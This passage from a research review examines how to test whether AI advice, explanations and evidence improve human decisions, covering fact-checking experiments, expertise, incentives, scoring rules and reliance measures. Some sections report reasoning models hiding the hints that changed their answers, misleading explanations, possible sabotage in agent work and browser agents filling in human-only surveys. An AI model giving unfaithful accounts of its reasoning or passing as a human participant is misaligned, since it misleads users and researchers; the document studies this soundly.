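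An explanation that people can't check can therefore raise their accuracy. Guo and colleagues describe a more useful way this may happen, in which a general statement about the AI's reliability leads people to use their own knowledge when it matters. But their reanalysis doesn't refute Fok and Weld's narrower claim about beating the AI, because even the best group in the hotel-review study scored well below the AI alone.

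### Does the stated reasoning show what influenced the answer?

Language models can write a fluent explanation for any answer, and readers may take it as a record of how the model reached that answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) tests whether the concepts a model mentions are the ones that most affect its answers, and warns that plausible but unfaithful explanations can make users overconfident.

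A common test plants a misleading hint in a question and checks whether the model's output acknowledges using it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with hints such as a professor's opinion or a supposedly leaked answer. When a hint changed the answer, the output acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Across models, the rate was only 35.5% for hints that suggested a previous answer to stay consistent with.

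These models write a long "thinking" text before the answer, and users often read only the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 cases where the model gave the wrong answer suggested by a hint, and searched both the thinking text and the answer for words related to that hint.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking and answer | 32.4% |
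| Thinking only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have seen the hint mentioned in about a third of cases. A participant who knew that an answer came from a professor's opinion might well have checked it.

The 55.4% figure is probably less exact than it looks. The search counted ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which are more likely to appear by chance in a long text than in a short one. The model might also have given some of the 10,506 wrong answers even without the hint. The rate also depends on how researchers detect an acknowledgement. Three methods applied to the same cases in the *Lie to Me* data gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

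Hint tests also check only whether models mention what influenced them. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which an explanation should mention a detail if and only if that detail changed the decision. Suppose researchers add a detail to each of 100 questions and the answer changes in 40. A model that mentions the detail in all 100 explanations would get a perfect score on a hint test, but its explanations would not show which details mattered. The explanations would be more informative if they mentioned the detail in 30 of the 40 cases where it changed the answer and 15 of the 60 where it didn't. The correlation between mention and influence would then be about 0.49, where 1 is perfect.

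A model's stated reasoning still helps somewhat in predicting what it will do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other AI models predicted how a model would answer related questions, with and without its explanations. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, removing 11.0 to 36.5% of the errors. The researchers also found highly misleading explanations, including one from Claude Opus 4.5 about whether a car should swerve to avoid pedestrians. But this study again measured how well the AI's output could be predicted, which was a poor guide to how well people decided in the food experiment.

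A faithful explanation can also accompany a wrong answer, because it may accurately describe reasoning that rests on a false belief. For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than being able to check the answer. Faithfulness probably matters more for a person who works with the same AI for months and wants to learn when it fails.

Asking a model for an explanation can also change its advice. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes answer less accurately when asked to explain themselves. If researchers generate answers separately for the groups with and without explanations, the groups may get advice of different quality. A safer method is to record each answer with its explanation once, then hide the explanation from one group.

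### Ten groups of fact-checkers

Jain and colleagues tested the parts of an AI's explanation separately. They trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for fact-checking and had it check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to real users. For each sentence, the AI listed the factual claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict of accurate or inaccurate. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs. They took the most common verdict among the remaining runs as the AI's answer, and the share of those runs that gave that verdict as its confidence.

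In the first wave, 475 people rated the sentences without the AI's help, though they could search the web. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI. The researchers then used confidence-based routing with a threshold of 62%, which sent 280 sentences to the raters. The raters' majority answer was right on 71.3% of these, compared with 60.5% for the AI. This raised accuracy on the full set to 89.3%.

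The second wave tested whether the AI could still help people on the sentences it was unsure about. The researchers split raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without the AI's output, and the other nine saw different parts of it. "Evidence" in the table means quotations the AI had selected, shown with its search results.

| What the group saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
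|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Evidence | Higher (79.3%) | No clear change (64.0%) |
| Evidence and reasoning | Higher | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | Higher | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | Higher (86%) | Lower |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | Higher (84%) | Lower |
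| Verdict | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Evidence without a verdict raised overall accuracy on these sentences from 67.3% to 73.3%, and was the only form of help that produced a statistically significant improvement. Raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdicts scored 69.8%. They were right on 86% of the sentences that the AI got right, about 15 points more than people working alone. Given their overall score, they must have been right on roughly 45% of the sentences that the AI got wrong, about 16 points less than the 61.5% for people working alone.

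All forms of help made people slower, so extra time might explain part of the benefit of evidence. But the group that saw only search results took the longest and did not improve. The AI's selection of useful quotations therefore seems to have mattered.

Showing raters two opposing outputs, as in a debate, had little effect. This display contained twice as much text as any other, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides. Raters may have ignored the display.

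The evidence group had the best results, and Jain and colleagues describe evidence as the only form of help that met the ideal of helping when the AI was right without hurting when it was wrong. Their table doesn't fully support "only". Three other groups also improved when the AI was right and did not do significantly worse when it was wrong. Those three groups did score lower than unaided raters on the AI's errors, and one of the drops narrowly missed significance. Evidence also did not significantly outperform most of the other forms of help in overall accuracy. Its advantage over no help had a *p*-value of 0.023, and a standard correction for nine comparisons would require a value below about 0.006.

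### The best form of help depends on the AI's error rate

The AI was wrong on almost 40% of the 280 sentences, far more often than its usual 12.3%. According to the formula for reweighting by error rate, people who saw evidence alone would be more accurate than people who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts only if the AI were wrong more than about 26% of the time. At its usual error rate, people who saw the reasoning and verdicts would score about 81%, and people who saw evidence alone would score about 77%.

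These predictions are rough, because people would probably do better in both groups on easier sentences. But they agree with a finding by Jain and colleagues that some fuller forms of help worked better than evidence when the AI was more confident. People who follow the AI's verdict on such sentences are usually right. The raters still did not outperform the AI over the full set, so their complementary performance depended on routing.

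Researchers could therefore choose the wrong display if they test displays on the wrong cases. If the AI will decide the easy cases alone, they should test displays on the cases left to people.

### What happened as the raters improved

The researchers ran the evidence display again with 264 people, this time collecting enough ratings per sentence to take majority votes. People from any earlier group could take part. The majority answer was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Routing with those answers gave 91.3% accuracy on the full set, compared with 89.3% using unaided raters from the first wave.

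In a later wave, individual raters from the same pool, working without help, had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy on all 1,918 sentences. The researchers again tested evidence alone and two fuller displays.

| When | Help | Individual accuracy on the 280 unsure sentences | Routing accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | None | – | 89.3% |
| Second wave | None | 67.3% | – |
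| Second wave | Evidence | 73.3% | – |
| Follow-up | Evidence | 75.1% | 91.3% |
| Later wave | None | 74.1% | 90.3% |
| Later wave | Evidence | No clear difference from no help | 90.5% |
| Later wave | Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 70.0% | 88.9% |

Evidence no longer clearly helped the raters, and the fullest display made them perform significantly worse than people without help. This may be because practised raters had learned to find good evidence themselves, but a confident verdict could still mislead them.

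These results also make the 91.3% harder to interpret. The researchers compared evidence-assisted raters from the follow-up with unaided raters from the first wave, who had less practice. By the later wave, unaided raters scored 74.1% on the unsure sentences, close to the 75.1% in the follow-up. Practice may therefore explain part of the 2-point gain in routing accuracy. The comparison within the second wave, 73.3% against 67.3%, is better evidence that the quotations helped.

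Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to experience with this and similar tasks. Better raters may also have been more likely to come back, which would raise the average even if nobody learned anything. Researchers would need to follow the same raters over time to separate these explanations.

In another test, raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. The bonus did not significantly change overall accuracy with or without help. Unaided raters did better with the bonus on the sentences the AI got wrong, at 67.1% compared with 61.4%, but the bonus did not reduce over-reliance among people who saw verdicts. Among raters offered the bonus, those who saw evidence were not significantly more accurate than those without help, at 72.4% compared with 68.9%. Evidence may therefore help people less when they are already trying hard.

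### How much the answer key and the threshold matter

The answer key also came from people. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence, and the majority label counted as correct. The researchers reviewed some of the labels and found them very accurate, but the fact-checkers may have made some of the same mistakes as the raters, especially on sentences that were hard to check.

A few such mistakes could change the result. On the 280 unsure sentences, the raters' majority beat the AI by 10.8 percentage points, or about 30 sentences. If the key wrongly marks the raters right and the AI wrong on a sentence, correcting it takes a point from the raters and gives one to the AI. Fifteen such corrections, about 5% of the 280 labels, would remove the raters' lead and therefore the gain from routing.

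Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they reported its accuracy, and they acknowledge that they had no separate set for choosing it. This tends to overstate the gain, because the threshold that does best on one sample may do so partly by luck. Routing did do better than the AI alone at a range of thresholds, and 62% still worked when the researchers collected new ratings. But those ratings were for the same sentences, with the same AI verdicts, so they don't show how well the threshold would work on new sentences. When Xu and colleagues chose thresholds on one set of questions and tested them on another, routing gained only 0.4 points.

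The scoring may also have affected the comparison between groups. Raters could answer that they were unable to assess a sentence, and the researchers counted this as wrong. If AI help makes people less willing to give that answer, as it did in the film experiments, accuracy can rise because they guess more often. Researchers can check for this by reporting "unable to assess" answers separately.

The paper gives two baseline scores for the raters' unaided majority in the first wave, 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in the appendix. The AI scored 87.7%, so its lead is either 7.1 or 3.0 percentage points, depending on which baseline is right.

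### Testing each part separately

Researchers should test advice, confidence, reasoning and evidence separately, and report accuracy separately for cases where the AI is right and where it is wrong. The raters who saw verdicts and reasoning were only 2.5 points more accurate overall than unaided raters, because a large gain when the AI was right was mostly offset by a large loss when it was wrong. The overall figures in the study by Shi and colleagues obscured a similar pattern.

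Testing every combination would need many participants, but seven groups are enough for the most useful comparisons. One group gets no help. The other six get the AI's answer alone, the answer with confidence, the answer with reasoning, the answer with an empty explanation, evidence alone, or evidence with the answer.

| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| No help and the answer | How people use plain advice |
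| The answer, with and without confidence | Whether confidence helps people decide when to follow the advice |
| The answer, with and without reasoning | Whether the argument adds anything to the advice |
| The answer with real reasoning and with an empty explanation | Whether the content matters, or just the presence of an explanation |
| No help and evidence alone | Whether the AI's research helps without its conclusion |
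| Evidence, with and without the answer | Whether the conclusion helps or misleads people who already have the evidence |

The empty explanation is a control, like the random highlights on hotel reviews. With a language model, it could be a fluent paragraph that restates the answer without giving any facts or arguments. If it raises accuracy as much as real reasoning does, the real reasoning probably works by persuasion.

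The parts can be difficult to separate completely. Even if researchers delete the verdict, people can usually infer it from the reasoning, so the "evidence and reasoning" groups in the fact-checking study probably knew what the AI had concluded. Evidence can also be one-sided. Jain and colleagues took their quotations from a run that had reached the AI's final verdict, so the selection may have favoured that verdict. To avoid this, researchers could ask a second AI that does not know the verdict to choose the quotations.

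They should also have experts judge whether the evidence is sound, because a wrong verdict can come with good evidence. In the taxi example, the AI gave the wrong answer but quoted the right rule. A person who uses that quotation to reach the correct answer has relied on the AI sensibly. If a misleading quotation persuades someone to accept a correct verdict, that person is lucky. Scoring people only by whether the verdict was right would miss both cases.

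## Who should take part, and how should they be instructed, paid and trained?

Participants should have roughly the same skill, information and motives as the people who will make the real decisions. Differences in any of these can change the result, even with the same task and AI. In the fact-checking study, for example, evidence that helped new raters did not clearly help practised ones.

### When laypeople can stand in for professionals

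Laypeople are the right participants when the public will use the system, as with a medical chatbot. They are often good enough for questions that don't depend on professional knowledge, such as whether an uninformative explanation makes people more willing to accept an answer.

Crowd workers are poor substitutes for professionals when catching the AI's errors takes training. A dermatologist may recognise a harmless mole that the AI has called dangerous, while a layperson can only decide how far to trust the AI. Professionals also have habits, such as dismissing alerts because older software gave too many false ones. A doctor who misses a cancer may harm a patient and face a lawsuit, while a crowd worker who makes a mistake loses a few cents. Doctors can also usually look at a patient's history or order another test, so an experiment that shows them only an image removes some of their advantage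 over the AI.

A person can have a large opportunity without knowing anything about the task. On questions with two options, someone who guesses is right on half of the AI's errors on average. With the 85% accurate AI from the 100-case example, her opportunity is 7.5 cases, almost the same as the 8 for the person who scores 70. But her risk is 42.5 cases instead of 23, and she can't tell which of her answers to keep.

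To measure the effect of expertise, researchers need people with different levels of skill to do the same task. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports one study in which dermatology staff diagnosed skin disease and another in which laypeople, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack. Any difference between the two groups could come from the task rather than their expertise.

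### One task, three levels of skill

*Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared people of different skill levels on a single task. The 58 participants were players of Stall Catchers, an online game that helps Alzheimer's researchers. Volunteers watch videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood in each vessel is flowing or has stalled.

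Each player judged 20 practice videos alone with feedback, 40 alone without feedback, 40 with an AI's advice and feedback, and 40 with advice but no feedback. The AI was simulated and always 75% accurate. The researchers grouped players by their scores on the 40 videos they judged alone without feedback.

| Group | Players | Practice, alone | Test, alone | Test, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16 | 53% | 51% | 67% |
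| Middle | 33 | 68% | 68% | 74% |
| High | 9 | 83% | 88% | 88% |

A study of only the low group would have found a large benefit from the AI, although the players still did worse than the AI alone. A study of only the high group would have found no benefit.

Grouping people by a test score and then measuring improvement from that same score can be misleading, because some low scorers were just unlucky and would improve anyway. Luck probably explains little of the low group's gain here, because its practice score was almost as low and was not used to form the groups.

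The kind of error the AI made also mattered. Players were better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones. One version of the AI caught 95% of the stalls but raised false alarms on 45% of the flowing vessels. With this version, the middle group rose from 70% to 80%, above the AI's 75%. This is complementary performance, but the result comes from only eight players.

Newer medical studies have had mixed results on whether experts or non-experts gain more from AI. A 2026 scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found nine studies in which the two groups improved by similar amounts, six in which non-experts improved more and two in which experts improved more. The definition of an expert varied across studies.

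Beginners don't always defer to AI advice more than experts do. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, medical students and primary care doctors diagnosed ear infections with advice that was 86% accurate. The students were the most likely to follow wrong advice and the most likely to stick with a wrong diagnosis when the advice was right. The most experienced doctors were the most accurate with the AI's help. But in *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a 2025 study of a disorder of the gullet, non-experts were more likely than experts to correct a mistake after good advice.

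Job titles and years of service are therefore rough guides to how someone will use advice. In a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors with more than five years' experience and those with less did not differ significantly in how much they improved. Researchers can do better by testing each participant's unaided skill on separate cases before the experiment and reporting results across the range of scores.

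### What participants must know before a choice can count as an error

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call a choice a mistake only if participants had enough information to work out the best one. Their paper appeared in 2025 under the title *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*. In one of their examples, a participant decides whether to book a flight after seeing an AI's prediction of whether it will be delayed. She needs to know the possible states (on time or delayed), her available actions (book or don't book) and the payoffs:

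| | Flight on time | Flight delayed |
|---|---|---|
| **Book** | +$0.50 | −$1.00 |
| **Don't book** | −$0.50 | +$0.80 |

If the probability of a delay is *p*, booking earns 0.5 − 1.5*p* dollars on average and not booking earns −0.5 + 1.3*p*. Booking is better when *p* is below about 36%, so a participant who books at 40% is making a mistake. The same choice would be correct if all errors cost the same, because the threshold would then be 50%.

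She also needs the base rate, which is how often flights are delayed, and some information about the AI's accuracy. Suppose the AI correctly classifies 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones, and it predicts a delay. If half of all flights are delayed, the chance of a delay is 80%, and she shouldn't book. If only 10 in 100 are delayed, the AI gives 8 correct warnings and 18 false ones, so the chance is 8 in 26, or 31%, and she should book despite the warning.

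If that flight turns out to be delayed, most studies would record under-reliance because she rejected correct advice, even though she made the best decision available. Hullman and colleagues therefore recommend comparing people with the best score anyone could get from the information provided, which is often below 100%.

Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Their standard applied to 39 of the studies, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions.

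| Did participants have enough information to find the best decision? | Studies |
|---|---|
| Yes, in every condition | 7 |
| Yes, in some conditions | 3 |
| No | 25 |
| The paper gave too little detail to tell | 4 |

Some studies gave participants enough information, but it was inaccurate. Researchers often stated the AI's accuracy on a large set of cases and then showed participants a sample on which it did better or worse. For example, Cabrera and colleagues told participants that the AI was 90% accurate, but it was right on 73% of the cases they saw. Participants who trusted the AI too much may have believed the instructions.

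A study that fails this standard can still be useful. If researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI and those with the AI are more accurate, the AI caused the difference. But the researchers can't conclude that either group reasoned badly.

The instructions should also include every action people could take in practice. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) recommends a "don't know" option for people who would normally decline to decide. Without one, some will accept the AI's answer only because they have to choose something, and the study will overestimate over-reliance.

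Professionals have knowledge that the instructions don't cover. Hullman and colleagues suggest recording each participant's prediction before showing them the AI's, then treating the task as a choice between the two. Researchers can then calculate the best choice without assuming that the participant has no prior knowledge.

### The objection that real decisions are underspecified too

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object that this standard excludes the decisions that matter most. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in fog with a storm approaching. An AI correctly tells her that the left path is shorter. She takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. The shortest path may have been the wrong thing to ask about. She could also have turned back, waited or called a more experienced hiker.

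Benk and Sokol call a problem "small-world" if its states, options and goals can all be listed, and "large-world" if some are unknown or unknowable. They argue that researchers often turn large-world problems into small-world ones to make them measurable, and so remove the hardest part, which is working out what the options and goals are. Benk and Sokol would judge a decision by whether the person framed the problem to fit their goals and chose a sensible strategy. They admit that few people would call the hiker's choice a success after a head injury, however good her reasoning.

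The two sides disagree less than it seems. Hullman and colleagues accept studies of open-ended decisions but call them descriptive. Benk and Sokol show that such studies matter, but they don't show how a researcher could call a choice wrong when nobody has settled on the person's goal. A fully specified experiment can test whether doctors use a cancer prediction well, but it can't test whether they would have thought to ask about the patient's wishes.

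Researchers can combine the two approaches. Hullman and colleagues suggest interviewing real decision-makers to find out what they value, and then giving new participants in a controlled experiment payoffs that reflect those values. If experienced doctors disagree about how many false alarms are worth one early diagnosis, researchers can run the experiment with more than one set of payoffs.

### Payment changes which decision is best

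Suppose participants screen 100 scans and must either clear each one or flag it as dangerous. One group earns 1 cent for every correct answer. Another starts with $2 and loses 1 cent for each false alarm and 10 cents for each missed danger.

People in the first group should flag a scan if danger is more likely than not. In the second group, clearing a scan with a probability of danger *p* costs 10*p* cents on average, and flagging it costs 1 − *p* cents, so people should flag whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%.

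| Chance of danger | Scans | Dangerous scans | Best action, paid per correct answer | Best action, misses cost ten times more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 3 | Clear | Clear |
| 20% | 30 | 6 | Clear | Flag |
| 80% | 10 | 8 | Flag | Flag |

Someone who follows the first policy misses 9 dangers, raises 2 false alarms and is 89% accurate. Someone who follows the second misses only 3 dangers but raises 26 false alarms, so her accuracy is 71%. If an AI labels each scan with the more likely answer, the second person overrules it on all 30 scans in the middle row and is wrong on 24 of them. She is doing what the researchers paid her to do, but judged by accuracy she appears to severely under-rely on the AI.

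Studies should score decisions by the same rule that determines pay. Only 7 of the 39 studies that Hullman and colleagues examined clearly did so throughout. Fourteen paid everyone a flat amount, which gives participants no indication of how to weigh different errors.

The payments also have to be large enough to motivate participants. In the example, the first policy costs 92 cents in penalties and the second costs 56. A participant who ignores the difference loses only 36 cents over 100 scans, so she may reasonably decide not to bother. Researchers can calculate this difference before recruiting.

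Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 papers on AI-assisted decisions by crowd workers. Bonuses appeared in 52, but only five papers discussed how the researchers explained the payment scheme to participants. In one, the researchers told participants that at least the top half would get a bonus, then paid it to everyone.

One study in the review paid a $5 bonus to anyone who was more than 65% accurate. If an AI is 85% accurate, people could earn a bonus like this by accepting every answer the AI gives, so the bonus would give them no reason to look for the AI's errors.

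Evidence on whether bonuses improve decisions is mixed. Kaur and colleagues cite one study in which rewards affected over-reliance and another in which the amount at stake did not affect trust. In the film-question experiments, payments made up for only part of the accuracy lost to bad AI advice. The stakes a bonus creates in an online study are also much lower than those of a doctor responsible for a patient.

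### How to reward honest confidence

Researchers often ask how confident participants are, and a badly designed bonus can encourage them to exaggerate. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 70% chance that a review is fake. If she earns a cent for every percentage point she puts on the correct answer, she earns the most on average by claiming to be certain that the review is fake.

A proper scoring rule is one under which people expect to earn the most by reporting what they actually believe. A common example is the quadratic or Brier rule. If *r* is the reported probability and *x* is 1 when the review is fake and 0 when it is genuine, the payment in dollars is 1 − (*x* − *r*)². For someone whose true belief is *p*, the average payment is:

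1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)²

Only the last term depends on her report, and it is smallest when *r* = *p*. For a true belief of 70%, the two rules pay these amounts on average:

| Reported probability | One cent per point on the correct answer | Quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 cents | 75 cents |
| 70% | 58 cents | 79 cents |
| 100% | 70 cents | 70 cents |

The payment rule only weakly discourages small exaggerations, since reporting 80% instead of 70% costs a participant only 1 cent. It also assumes that people want to maximise their average earnings, so those who dislike risk may report a number closer to 50%. Most participants don't need the formula. Researchers can tell them that honest reports earn the most on average, show a few examples and check that they understood. One study in the review by Kaur and colleagues included a question about the payment rule in its comprehension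 test.

If participants report their probabilities honestly, researchers can also work out what each person should do under different payoffs. Someone who thinks a scan has a 20% chance of showing something dangerous should clear it if misses and false alarms carry the same penalty, but flag it if the penalty for a miss is ten times as large. If she reports 20% and clears the scan despite the larger penalty, she understood the scan but chose the wrong action.

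### What people can learn in thirty cases

The typical study in the 2024 meta-analysis had one session of about 30 trials and no practice, and only 10 of the 74 gave any participants feedback. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the reply that made this point, adds that just three of those ten looked at how people's use of the AI changed over time.

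Thirty trials give a participant little chance to learn when an AI fails. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of ordinary cases and 45% of unusual ones, and a fifth of cases are unusual. Its overall accuracy is 85%. In 30 trials with feedback, a participant sees about six unusual cases and three or four errors among them, which could easily look like bad luck. Over 300 trials, she sees about 60 unusual cases and 33 errors among them. If she is right 70% of the time on her own for both types, she can learn to follow the AI on ordinary cases and her own judgment on unusual ones. Together they would then score 90%, but a 30-trial study would probably miss this improvement.

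Feedback may matter most when the AI explains itself, because people can then learn which explanations tend to accompany errors. In studies with explanations, the average effect for human-AI teams, relative to the better of the human and the AI alone, was *g* = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. The 95% interval for the first figure is −0.18 to 0.48, so the evidence for complementary performance is weak. Berger and colleagues found no evidence that feedback made a difference in studies without explanations. These comparisons are between different studies, so something other than feedback could explain the pattern.

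Brief feedback may also have little effect. The Stall Catchers players scored 75% on 40 videos with the AI and feedback, then 73% on the next 40 without feedback.

A better test would randomly assign people to get feedback or no feedback, run several sessions, and plot accuracy over time separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. Nobody should get feedback in the last session, so that it measures what people have learned. Repeated sessions would also show whether people become less careful after a long run of good advice.

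In many real settings, people get little feedback on their decisions. Judges and lenders see outcomes only for the people they released or lent to, which is called the selective labels problem. A doctor who dismisses a growth as harmless may not find out for years that it was cancer, and someone who approves an AI agent's work may never discover that it contained sabotage.

An experiment with full feedback may overestimate how well teams perform in such settings. Researchers could add a group that gets only the feedback people would get in practice. If full feedback helps a lot, an employer could provide some of it by training staff on old cases with known answers.

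### Participants who secretly use AI

The unaided condition measures human ability only if participants actually work without AI. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for secret use of language models in their July and August 2025 online survey about drones. They suspected 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. The main signs were copying survey text, pasting in long passages from elsewhere and admitting to using AI. They could not confirm who had used it.

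These rates may not apply to decision experiments. The survey asked for opinions, so participants had no right answer to look up, and it paid a flat fee. A bonus for accuracy gives people a stronger reason to consult a chatbot.

Secret chatbot use is also harder to detect in a decision experiment than in the survey, where participants had to write answers and many apparently pasted them in. Someone judging whether a review is fake can photograph the screen, ask a chatbot and click a button, which leaves no pasted text to detect. Xu and Malkin also recorded how often people switched browser tabs, but this measure missed some suspected users and flagged many other people. Looking for unusually fast responses would not have helped, because suspected users tended to take longer than everyone else.

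The usual quality checks were designed to catch inattentive people. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AIs, prohibited participants from using generative AI, but its reported exclusion rules would not reliably catch someone who broke the ban. They covered failed attention checks, very fast completion and mechanical response patterns.

If 20% of the "unaided" group in the 100-case example copy their answers from an AI as accurate as the one in the study, the group's score rises from 70 to 73, and the apparent benefit of the AI's advice falls from 11 points to 8. If 84% copy, the group scores about 83, and the group given the advice appears to do worse than the group supposedly working alone.

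Cheating also changes the measured opportunity. If the cheaters use the same AI as the study, they repeat its errors, and at 20% cheating the opportunity falls from 8 cases to 6.4. If they use a newer model than the one being tested, the opportunity may look larger than it is, because the researchers would credit people with corrections that came from a better AI.

Asking people not to use AI takes little effort and may help. On Prolific, suspected AI use fell from four of 50 people to none when Xu and Malkin explained why they needed human answers and asked participants to agree to work without AI. The difference was not statistically significant. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers who use crowd workers, cautions that telling participants not to use AI may give some of them the idea.

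Blocking copy and paste worked less well. Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5% of Mechanical Turk participants still used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions.

Browser agents, which can fill in a whole survey by themselves, are a newer problem. Xu and Malkin tested three in February 2026. Google's Gemini refused every time. Anthropic's Claude completed some surveys but refused all 30 that asked for answers without AI, while Perplexity's agent completed 7 of those 30. When Claude and Perplexity's agent finished a survey, they nearly always said they were AI if asked, so asking is worthwhile, although a user could tell an agent to lie.

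The best way to guard against unaided participants secretly using AI is probably to supervise some of them. Researchers can have a random subset of the unaided group work in a laboratory or on a recorded screen, and compare their accuracy with the rest of that group's. They can also run popular chatbots on the same cases. If unsupervised participants make the chatbots' unusual mistakes much more often than supervised ones do, some of them are probably using AI.

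Removing suspected cheaters afterwards can create a new bias. People in the unaided group have more reason to cheat, so researchers will remove more people from that group. If cheaters are mostly people who find the task hard, the remaining unaided participants will be more skilled than the assisted group, and the AI's advice will look less useful than it is. Researchers should set exclusion rules in advance and report the results with and without the people they removed.

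## How should performance and reliance be measured, and how much data is needed?

Researchers need to measure both overall accuracy and how well people use the AI's advice, because a team can score well overall even when people fail to catch the AI's errors. A study usually needs thousands of decisions on hundreds of different cases to detect a realistic gain.

### Why agreement and trust are poor measures

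Researchers often measure reliance by how often people agree with the AI. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, explain why researchers can infer little about the quality of decisions from this rate. Suppose an AI makes ten recommendations on two-option questions, and seven are right. A person who follows seven recommendations and overrides three agrees with the AI 70% of the time, whichever three she overrides. She scores 100% if she overrides the three wrong recommendations, but 40% if she overrides three right ones.

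Accuracy can also rise just because people agree with the AI more often, for example when its explanations are persuasive. If seven of the AI's ten recommendations are correct, someone who follows seven at random scores 58% on average, and someone who follows all ten scores 70%.

Questionnaires about trust measure an attitude, which may not match what people do. A nurse may distrust a system and still follow it because she has no time to check. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between how much people said they relied on the AI and how often they followed its advice was 0.425, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report relying on the AI less, so high reported reliance may partly reflect a lack of checking.

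### Splitting accuracy by whether the AI was right

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why it helps to measure reliance on correct and wrong advice separately. Participants got either one combined recommendation or separate recommendations for different kinds of data, with or without written explanations. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with combined advice and 3.8 with separate advice. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The gain came from accepting correct advice more often, and the paper warns against treating it as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

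With explanations, the odds of overriding wrong advice were 0.91 times as high as without them (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.20). From a rate of 40% without explanations, that interval includes both a fall to about 32% and a rise to about 44%, so the study also doesn't establish that explanations leave the rate unchanged.

### Two rates of reliance

Accuracy on the AI's errors still doesn't distinguish people who had the right answer and gave it up from people who never had it. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) separated these situations with two rates. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes them in a review of reliance measures. Both rates require people to answer before they see the AI's advice.

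- **Relative AI reliance:** among the cases that a person first answered wrongly and then got correct advice on, the share that she changed to the correct answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** among the cases that she first answered correctly and then got wrong advice on, the share on which she kept her answer.

Suppose three people judge the same 40 two-option cases and give the same first answers. The last three columns show how many of their final answers are right.

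| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | 12 | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 6 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **40** | **32** | **32** | **32** |

Ana's relative AI reliance is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%, and her relative self-reliance is 3 ÷ 6, or 50%. The other measures for the three people are:

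| Measure | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement with the AI | 85% | 100% | 70% |
| Accuracy when the AI is right | 91% | 100% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI is wrong | 38% | 0% | 75% |
| Relative AI reliance | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | 50% | 0% | 100% |

All three improve from 65% accuracy on their first answers to 80%, the same as the AI. But Ben accepts all of the AI's advice, while Cara never gives up a right answer and ignores half of the AI's correct advice when she is wrong. An employer who wants someone to catch the AI's errors should prefer Cara, but couldn't tell that from the accuracy scores alone.

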